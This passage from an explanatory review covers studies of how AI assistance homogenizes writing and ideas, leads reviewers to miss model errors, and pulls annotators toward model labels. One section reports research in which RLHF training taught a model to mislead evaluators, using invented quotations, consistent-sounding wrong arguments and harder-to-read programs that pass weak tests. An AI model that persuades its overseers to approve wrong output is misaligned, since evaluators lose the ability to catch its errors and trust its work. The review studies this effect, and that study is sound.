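Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) reports the same pattern as the example of the grandmother's present. The researchers asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

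Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. But stories in both groups were closer to their group's average story. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity score rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. Scores among people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of that range.

Readers rated each story by itself, and a plot can seem novel to someone who has not read the other stories based on the same idea. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the tool but the stories become less varied as a group.

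### Do people from different cultures start to write alike?

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans completed four short writing tasks in English. They wrote about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw inline completions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell the model to favor either culture, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

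The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country, but the effect was smaller (d = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans).

The paper's p values for these comparisons are too small, because the test treats the 2,784 pairs of essays written without suggestions as separate observations, although only 53 people wrote them. The effect sizes are more useful, but they come from just 118 people.

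In a separate test that avoids counting pairs, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell from an essay's embedding whether the writer was Indian or American. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. On the emails alone, which gave writers little chance to name a local dish or festival, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so with suggestions the classifier could detect almost no sign in the emails of where the writer came from. If we count each email once, a drop of this size would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.004).

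The researchers conclude that Indians moved toward American writing more than the reverse. Indian essays written with AI became more similar to American essays written without it (d = 0.22), and the opposite shift was about half as large (d = 0.12), but they did not report a test of the difference. Both groups may have moved toward the model's style, which was already closer to American writing. The evidence that people changed what they chose to write about is weaker still. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions named sushi as their favorite food, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, which could easily be chance.

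Variety within a text and variety between texts need separate measures, as one result shows. Without AI, Indian participants used a smaller share of different words per essay than Americans did. With AI, the Indian participants' share rose and the two groups were about equal, but the Indian essays also became more similar to one another.

### How general is the effect?

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies. People working with AI produced slightly more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27, where g is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations), but their ideas were much less varied (g = −0.86, 95% interval −1.33 to −0.40).

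For the second figure, the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The average rests on only six comparisons from four studies, and these disagreed so much that the average does little to predict the effect on any particular task. Given the reported spread, the true effect in a new study could plausibly range from an enormous reduction to a modest increase. Dropping the most extreme comparison shrinks the average to −0.66. One of the four studies also appears to compare stories by people with stories by 60 models, rather than with stories by people using a model.

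In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed experiments in which each participant submitted one idea. Across five experiments, ideas were less varied with ChatGPT. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. HR Dive reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with somebody else's, and that nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from people without AI was unique, according to Penn Today. The 94% figure applies only to this task, in which the two odd ingredients probably left the model with one obvious answer.

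Improvements in models since then may have reduced the problem somewhat. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' product ideas with ideas generated entirely by models. Ideas from GPT-4 were seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top tenth for customers' interest in buying them, but they were more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Combining ideas from several companies' models, or giving the model a different persona each time, brought the variety almost up to the human level.

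These results describe what models suggest, but a person may reject or change those suggestions. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), most research on the subject compares text from models alone with text from people alone. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a 2025 review, concludes that the evidence of lost variety outweighs the evidence that models add to it, but much of that evidence may not apply to people who use suggestions selectively.

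In at least one experiment, ChatGPT's suggestions made a group's ideas more varied, though no more creative individually. More than 800 people from over 40 countries saw example ideas before contributing one of their own, and the effect appeared when many of the examples came from ChatGPT. The comparison group saw ideas from earlier participants rather than no examples. Human examples can also make people's ideas more alike, so this result does not conflict with the finding that people who see no examples produce more varied ideas.

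### Copying from one source, or losing one's own ideas?

Two different processes could make people's work more alike. In the first, many people take text or ideas from the same source. Meincke favors this explanation and told Knowledge at Wharton that fewer distinct ideas are unsurprising because "they all come from the same underlying distribution". The second is fixation, in which a suggestion blocks alternatives that the person would otherwise have thought of. This resembles the experience of the developer who said that starting with the tool left her thinking its code was the only way to go.

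The remedy depends on why the range narrows. If people are copying from one source, giving them different models or more varied suggestions should restore the variety. If suggestions instead keep people from thinking of alternatives, each person would still explore less, even if everyone got stuck on a different idea.

To see what evidence could separate the two, suppose we pick one passage at random from each of two writers' texts and ask how similar the passages are. If a share u of each text comes from suggestions, the average similarity is roughly

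S = u²·m + 2u(1−u)·x + (1−u)²·p

where m is the similarity between two suggested passages, x is the similarity between a suggested passage and one that the other person wrote, and p is the similarity between two passages that people wrote themselves. Copying can raise S while p stays the same as among people who have no assistant. If suggestions also block people's own ideas in a similar way, p should rise. The formula also shows why copying may have only a small effect on whole texts. When u is one third, as in the essays by Padmakumar and He's writers, both passages come from suggestions in only one pair in nine.

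Padmakumar and He used keystroke logs to examine the text that people wrote themselves. The most common five-word phrases in this text had about the same distribution with either model as with no assistant. The main points people contributed were also no more alike with the feedback-tuned model than with the base model. The extra similarity came mainly from the text the feedback-tuned model had supplied, which supports copying as the explanation.

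This does not rule out blocking, for two reasons. First, repeated phrases are a coarse measure, because a person can follow a suggested topic in entirely new words, as people did in the reanalysis of the social media experiment. Second, people with an assistant write only the parts they don't leave to the model. If they leave it the obvious parts, their own sentences should look more varied than usual, which could hide a loss of ideas. Padmakumar and He recognize a version of this problem and do not compare people's own main points with those in essays written without a model.

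The story experiment is less helpful here because it cannot show whether writers lost any ideas of their own. They typed every word themselves, but following a suggested plot still counts as copying here. Their stories were about 5% more similar to the idea they had received than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen idea, which shows that they used the ideas.

### Fixation with an image generator

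One study measured fixation more directly, but with a tool that generates images instead of text. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone saw an example character with 14 distinctive features. A third then worked with no further help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

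The researchers counted how many features of the example reappeared in each sketch. Their estimates correspond to about 3.3 features in a typical sketch with no help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. There is fairly strong evidence that each tool increased copying of the example. The difference between the tools is very small compared with its uncertainty, so it only weakly supports the paper's claim that Midjourney caused more fixation than image search.

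People repeated features from the researchers' example, which those without a tool had also seen. Copying from Midjourney therefore does not explain the result, unless people described the example in their prompts and the pictures reproduced its features. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think fixation arose both while people wrote prompts and while they responded to the images. Using either tool also left less time for sketching, which may have kept people closer to the first thing they saw.

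Even a fixation score is a count of copied features, and does not show that people could not think of anything else. Some may have assumed the example showed what the client wanted, although its caption said it was for reference only.

### What happens when the tool is gone?

A suggestion that blocks other ideas might keep blocking them after it disappears. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested this with 460 people who thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. For three rounds, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and a third saw neither. After a one-minute computer game, everyone worked without help on a new object.

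In that last round, people who had previously seen ideas did not differ significantly from those who had never had help, either in the originality of their ideas (p = 1.0) or in the variety of each person's ideas (p = 0.75). People who had seen strategies came up with less original (p = 0.009) and less varied (p = 0.017) ideas. Kumar and colleagues also report that ideas from different people in the strategy group remained more alike, but this comparison looks more precise than it is because they based it on 150 random draws from the same pool of ideas.

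The lasting effect of the strategies resembles blocking, but copying can explain it too. A strategy such as combining the object with something else works for a shoe as well as for a tire, so people could have remembered it and used it again. The ideas were tied to particular objects, so someone fixated on turning a tire into a swing would have had little trouble dropping that idea when asked about a bottle. The null result for the ideas therefore makes it less likely that seeing ideas reduces creativity in general, but it is weak evidence about whether a suggestion blocks other solutions to the same problem.

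The rounds with the tool provide a slightly better test. People who saw seven ideas for an object produced sets of ideas as varied as those of people who saw none (p = 1.0), and different people's ideas were no more alike. Each person saw a random seven from a pool of 20, and many evidently preferred their own ideas, since they submitted about two fewer than they were shown. The copying explanation predicts this lack of narrowing when the suggestions are varied and people use only some of them, although borrowing from a varied list could also have made up for some lost ideas.

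A clearer experiment would show everyone in one group the same suggestions, each person in a second group a different set, and a third group none. Partway through a single task, the experimenters would remove the suggestions and ask for more ideas, excluding any close to those already shown. If ideas narrow because people share a source, the second group's ideas should be about as varied as the third's. If suggestions block alternatives, the first two groups should run out of new ideas sooner than the third.

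## How often do people miss errors when they review model output?

When a task has a right answer, researchers can count the errors in a model's output and see how many a reviewer misses. One example is the insecure code that programmers kept in their finished work. They have also counted errors in fact-checking, business advice, short programs, medical diagnoses and summaries.

### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

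A miss occurs when a reviewer accepts a wrong output, and a false alarm occurs when a reviewer rejects a right one. If a share q of the output is wrong, the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong output (the detection rate) and rejects a share a of the right output, then

accuracy = q·d + (1−q)·(1−a)

When a model is usually right, a reviewer's overall accuracy depends more on accepting correct output than on catching errors. A reviewer can therefore become more accurate while catching fewer errors.

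Suppose a fact-checker reviews 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Working from her own notes, she catches 6 of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 18 of the 90 right ones, so she judges 78 correctly. When the model adds a fluent explanation to each answer, she catches only 3 of the wrong answers but rejects only 9 of the right ones, so she judges 84 correctly. If 40 of the 100 answers had been wrong, the same changes in her rates of rejecting wrong and right answers would have lowered the number she judged correctly from 72 to 66.

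As with the planted code flaws, some people would have made the same error without the model. Measuring the model's effect therefore requires a control group that works without it, which several of the best-known studies lack.

### Fact-checking with right and wrong explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that included an unaided group. In it, 80 online workers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false, and half of the claims were true. The claims were hard because people had written them, using Wikipedia, to fool others.

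The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim. Each of the other four also saw something different: ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides, or the passages together with the single explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

Overall, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages, so the explanation looks like the best tool. The table separates the claims ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong. The last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for someone who accepts everything or guesses, and 100 for a perfect reviewer. The figures for people who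 did not see ChatGPT's verdict show how they did on the same claims.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

People who read a wrong explanation missed 65% of the errors. Without help, people got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the explanations added about 14 points. Si and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, and the reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 31 points. The paper's p values match one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, and this difference is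 just significant on such a test (p ≈ 0.05). The evidence is stronger that people with a wrong explanation were less accurate than people with passages. The difference was 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36.

Wrong explanations from ChatGPT lowered people's accuracy in judging claims by 14 percentage points compared with no help. This is much smaller than the 52-point gap between their accuracy with right explanations (87%) and with wrong ones (35%). Right explanations raised accuracy by 26 points over no help, which accounts for half of that gap. The remaining 12 points arise because the claims ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people without help.

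At these rates, explanations would be better than no help if fewer than about 65% of them were wrong, but better than the passages only if fewer than about 30% were wrong. A fact-checker with no time to read the passages may therefore want to use the explanation. One who can spend another minute and a half per claim gets similar accuracy from the passages and catches more of ChatGPT's errors.

Giving people both passages and an explanation did not combine the advantages of each. These people caught 43% of ChatGPT's errors, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages, even though they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and so evidently read the passages. The difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit the idea that people use evidence less well once they have seen an answer.

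When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One true claim said, in flowery language, that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery where he was buried. A reader can catch this kind of error without knowing anything about Hughes, but only if the explanation includes details that contradict its verdict.

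### Consultants with a task that GPT-4 handled badly

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on tasks that GPT-4 was good at, inventing and marketing a new shoe. Of these, the consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and received much higher ratings for quality.

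The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's three brands its chief executive should invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post by co-author Ethan Mollick on the blog One Useful Thing, explains that the researchers designed the task to exploit GPT-4's blind spots so that it would give a wrong but convincing answer.

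Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. Access to the model therefore raised the error rate from about 16% to 29% without the introduction and 40% with it. According to the paper's abstract, consultants using AI were 19% less likely to be correct, but the difference is 19 percentage points, or about 23% in relative terms.

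Comparison with the study's unaided group gives a minimum for how many people the model misled. Of the consultants who would have been right alone, at least 16% were wrong with GPT-4, and at least 29% were wrong with GPT-4 and the introduction. The true shares would be higher if GPT-4 also corrected some who would otherwise have chosen the wrong brand. These figures are not quite miss rates, because some consultants may have used GPT-4 only to polish their writing or steered it to the right brand.

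The introduction to prompting, which included videos and examples of effective use, did not protect consultants from errors. It may have led to more of them, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance (p = 0.08). Compared with the unaided group, which took 38 minutes, consultants with GPT-4 alone finished about 7 minutes sooner, and those who also received the introduction finished about 11 minutes sooner.

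Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear, persuasive and well reasoned each recommendation was. The average was 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with both GPT-4 and the introduction. Wrong recommendations also scored higher when the writer had used GPT-4. A manager who relied on the quality of the argument would thus have had less reason to question a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 than one written without it.

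### When a wrong answer becomes more convincing

Developers often train language models on human judgments of their answers, which rewards answers people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch. The study compared people's judgments of output from two versions of a model, one from before the training and one from after, without telling them which version had produced it.

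Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged answers to questions about a long text. The model chose one of two possible answers to each question and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes and could consult the text. Another ten people, all students with experience in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

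Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a miss, meaning the approval of a wrong output. The table gives the miss rates and the overall error rates. The researchers trained the question-answering model once on ratings of similar answers and once on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests, which stood in for human approval.

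| Task and training | Misses before | Misses after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly made the model more accurate, but people approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs afterward, and their error rate in judging them rose by 14.4 points. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, almost all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Under the same assumption, about 8 of the 9 extra points for the model trained on general preferences went to wrong answers.

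The miss rates cover only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong one and differed only in how they argued for it. The results for questions therefore show unusually clearly how much a more convincing argument can matter.

The study had no unaided group, so the 65% and 70% do not show how much worse the evaluators did than they would have done alone. Many people might have chosen the wrong answer without any argument for it, because it was always the option that had received the most votes from earlier readers, and the questions that both versions of the model got wrong were probably harder than average. But difficulty cannot explain the rise of about 24 points, because the questions were the same before and after.

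The evaluators do not seem to have put in less effort after the model's training. On the questions, they used the full three minutes with both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers and over 70% of the people judging answers made more errors after the model's training.

Training removed some of the clues people use to find errors. The earlier version's arguments sometimes supported one answer at the start and the other at the end, much like the contradictions that helped the fact-checkers. The later version's arguments were more consistent and used invented quotations and statistics to support wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests. One wrong program that its evaluator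 judged correct passed only 27% of a full set of tests, while the earlier version's program, whose error was easy to find, passed 58%.

These evaluators worked under tight time limits and might have done better with more time. Even so, the results show that a reviewer's detection rate depends partly on the output. The same person can be just as careful and still miss more errors after the model changes.

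### Doctors given flawed advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in medical advice. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary medical resources.

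The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive error-free recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

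These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the share of correct first choices in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points, or 37 using the adjusted figure. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably even larger among those who did.

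All the doctors in this trial had access to advice. The trial shows that the content of the advice changed their diagnoses, which is a suggestion effect, but not that flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. Part of the gap between the groups may be due to good advice helping the other group. In the fact-checking experiment, for example, comparing right with wrong explanations, adjusted for difficulty, would give a gap of 40 points, of which only 14 are harm relative to no help. The trial also cannot show whether the course reduced the harm, because all the doctors had taken it. The table shows which comparison each study used.

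| Study | Wrong judgments with the flawed output | Comparison | Wrong judgments in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 65% | Same claims, no help | 51% |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | 29%, or 40% with the introduction | Same task, no AI | 16% |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | 65% and 70% | Same wrong answers, earlier arguments | 41% and 47% |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 48% | Earlier version's wrong programs | 30% |
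| Qazi and colleagues | 24%, with flawed advice in half of the cases | Same cases, error-free advice | 10% |

In an experiment with radiologists, accuracy depended even more on whether the suggestion was right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

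These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they too combine the benefit of the former with the harm of the latter. An average can easily hide the value of expertise. The experienced radiologists did almost no better than beginners when the suggestions were right, so they would look only slightly better in a test where nearly all the suggestions were right. Expertise did not reliably protect the security specialists who received flawed code, so its benefit may depend on the task.

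Doctors can also lose accuracy by failing to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who used only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good suggestions (false alarms), and others may never have asked the questions that would have led to such suggestions. Either way, doctors who rejected more of the model's output to avoid missing its errors could have lost a lot of accuracy.

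Flawed advice in an experiment may also influence people more than a model does in an ordinary clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot during real consultations and others did not. A classifier trained to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart did little better than chance (p = 0.81), and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. These results suggest that doctors did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale, but they don't measure how often doctors missed its errors, because notes that look alike overall could still contain a few.

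### Do reviewers find more errors when a model criticizes the work?

In all of these studies, the model offered an answer or a finished piece of work, but a model can also look for faults in an existing answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this with summaries of short stories and articles in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then listed as many faults in the summaries as they could find, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

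The unaided reviewers missed the planted flaw 73% of the time, and those with the model's criticisms missed it 55% of the time. The 95% interval for this 18-point difference, calculated from the reported standard errors, is about 4 to 32 points. The criticisms had little effect on how long the reviewers took.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged 73% of the criticisms from unaided reviewers to be valid, and 71% of those from reviewers with help, so the quality of the criticisms hardly changed. But reviewers with help made more of them. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Someone who has to act on every criticism would therefore have more mistaken ones to deal with.

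The same reviewers also judged model-written summaries in which nobody had planted flaws. Unaided reviewers criticized 54% of these summaries, while those with help criticized 78% and gave lower ratings. The additional criticisms could include some that sounded right but were wrong, which is harder to check without planted flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran a similar test at OpenAI with programs written by ChatGPT. Some contained bugs inserted by contractors, and others contained ChatGPT's own bugs. Reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote a critique of each program, usually taking around 50 minutes. Some reviewers started from scratch, while others started from a critique by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults.

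Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. On ChatGPT's own bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique covered the serious problems more completely than those who worked alone. The assisted reviewers also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than the unaided ones, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. McAleese and colleagues think the unaided reviewers missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. Haste cannot be the main reason, because these reviewers had plenty of time, unlike the evaluators with only a few minutes per answer.

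The reviewers mainly removed bad criticisms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, and the combined critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's alone. CriticGPT's comments may already have covered most of what the reviewers would have noticed, or the reviewers may have stopped looking once they had a list.

In another test, the researchers used answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem with one of these answers, a reviewer who read the criticism substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reading a criticism, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticized, which were presumably worse than average.

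### Why might a criticism work differently from an answer?

With a criticism in hand, a reviewer knows where to look for an error, even in a program that seems sound. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program for the folder task from the Stanford security study, with `/safedir` as the permitted folder. The program checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT's criticism was that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer can confirm this quickly by trying `/safedir-old`, even if she would never have thought of it herself.

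A reviewer who accepts every answer from a model misses all of its errors. But reviewers who are given a critique of the answer and accept all of it will catch every real error it identifies, and raise a false alarm for each criticism that is wrong. The higher detection rates in the critique studies therefore do not show that the reviewers were thinking more independently.

Whether the tradeoff between false alarms and missed errors is worthwhile depends on how much harm each does. For a programmer, a false alarm may waste a few minutes, while a missed bug may reach thousands of users. In medicine, a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary test or deprive a patient of the right treatment.

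The fact-checkers who saw ChatGPT's explanations for both sides of a claim caught more of its errors than those who saw a single explanation (56% instead of 35%), but they also went wrong more often on the claims it had judged correctly (27% instead of 13%). ChatGPT could argue persuasively for the wrong side. When it explained both sides of a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, some readers believed the explanation that he was third over the one that correctly said he was fifth. The opposing explanations were less useful because these readers had no passages to check them against.

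A critic can also cause reviewers to miss the flaws it doesn't mention. A reviewer who sees three criticisms may assume that the rest of the work is sound, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulation overlooked events that their aid had not reported. The overall detection rates in the critique studies could hide this effect, because the extra flaws that reviewers find with the critic's help may outnumber the ones they stop looking for. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often reviewers with and without the critic find the flaws that it missed.

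## Do people's labels drift toward the ones a model proposes?

Researchers use annotators' labels to study texts or to train and test models. Because a model can propose labels cheaply, many projects now ask people only to approve or correct them. Some labeling tasks have a right answer, like the fact-checking and diagnosis tasks in which reviewers missed errors. In others, reasonable people disagree, for example about whether a speaker is expressing trust in a community organization. Researchers can measure how far people's labels move toward the model's in such a task, even though they can't just count mistakes.

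### Labeling conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people hired online made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of them labeled quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions, using 20 possible labels such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose family had influenced a health decision. Five people labeled each of the 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

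One group worked without suggestions. Under each quote, a second group saw a list of labels proposed by GPT-4, headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth group saw the proposed labels already highlighted among the answer options. The researchers repeated the plain list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and again with quotes from conversations in Boston, which had 41 possible labels.

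The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotes, people took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question asking people to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community better, but did no better on simple questions that checked whether they had understood the task.

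The table gives the share of the model's proposed labels that the annotators of the New York quotes also chose. The unaided figures are for GPT-4's proposals.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions (three formats) | Llama suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81% to 87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56% to 65% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28% to 38% | 30% |

Mentioning AI evidently made little difference, since people accepted most of GPT-4's labels in every format. Highlighting the labels in advance raised full agreement the most, from 8% to 38%.

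Majority voting probably makes the shift look larger than the change in each person's behavior. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing a doubtful label unaided and a 70% chance when a model suggests it. The chance that at least three of five annotators choose it then rises from 32% to 84%. Annotators who see the same suggestion are also less independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

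### How can a model's score rise if the model hasn't changed?

Developers often test a model by comparing its labels with people's. Suppose unaided annotators agree with a model on 60 of 100 items. If annotators see the model's labels first, and the suggestions flip half of the other 40, measured agreement becomes 80%, although the model is exactly the same. In general, if unaided agreement is a and suggestions flip a share f of the disagreements, measured agreement is

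a + f(1−a)

which reaches 100% for any model, however bad, if people accept everything.

Drift toward a model's suggestions can also make the worse of two models look better. Suppose unaided annotators label 100 items yes or no. The first model agrees with them on 60 items, and the second agrees on 70, including 50 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40. If the annotators then see the first model's suggestions and change their labels on a random half of the 40 items where they had disagreed with it, the first model's score rises from 60% to 80%. The second model gains about as many matches as it loses, so it still scores about 70% and now appears worse than the first.

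Schroeder and Roy's team measured the inflation with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the model's labels that people also chose, and recall (R) is the share of people's labels that the model also chose. Then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If a model gives a label to 20 quotes and people give it to 10, with 6 in common, then precision is 0.30, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.40. If people then see the model's suggestions and add the label to ten more of the quotes it chose, both have labeled 20 quotes, with 16 in common, and F1 rises to 0.80.

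The actual increases were nearly as large. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against unaided labels, and 0.79 when they scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase for any label was GPT-4's on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's score for discussing life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81, perhaps because the unaided labels already largely agreed with it. Some labels applied to only four of the 200 quotes in the unaided set, so the increases for single labels are imprecise. But GPT-4's score rose on 19 of the 20 labels and Llama's on all 20.

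Researchers found the same problem before language-model assistants existed. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested it with parsers, programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student labeled the grammar from scratch and another checked the result. Two others each corrected a different parser's output. The table shows how often each parser's answer matched the three sets of labels.

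| Labels used for scoring | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Written by one person, checked by another | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored about equally well against the human labels, but each scored clearly higher than the other on labels that had started as its own output. Each also scored higher on the other parser's corrected output than on the human labels, because both parsers produced some answers that people working from scratch would not have given. Language models may have a similar overlap. On the New York quotes, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) more closely than either model's labels matched those of unaided people. Taking suggestions from one model and testing another may therefore reduce the inflation without removing it.

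### Who rejects a wrong label?

Models produced the suggestions in the experiment with the New York quotes, but Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) wrote their own for *Bias in the Loop*, so they knew which were wrong. Their 2,784 participants, all US residents, looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On each screen, they saw a figure "according to the AI" and were asked whether it was correct.

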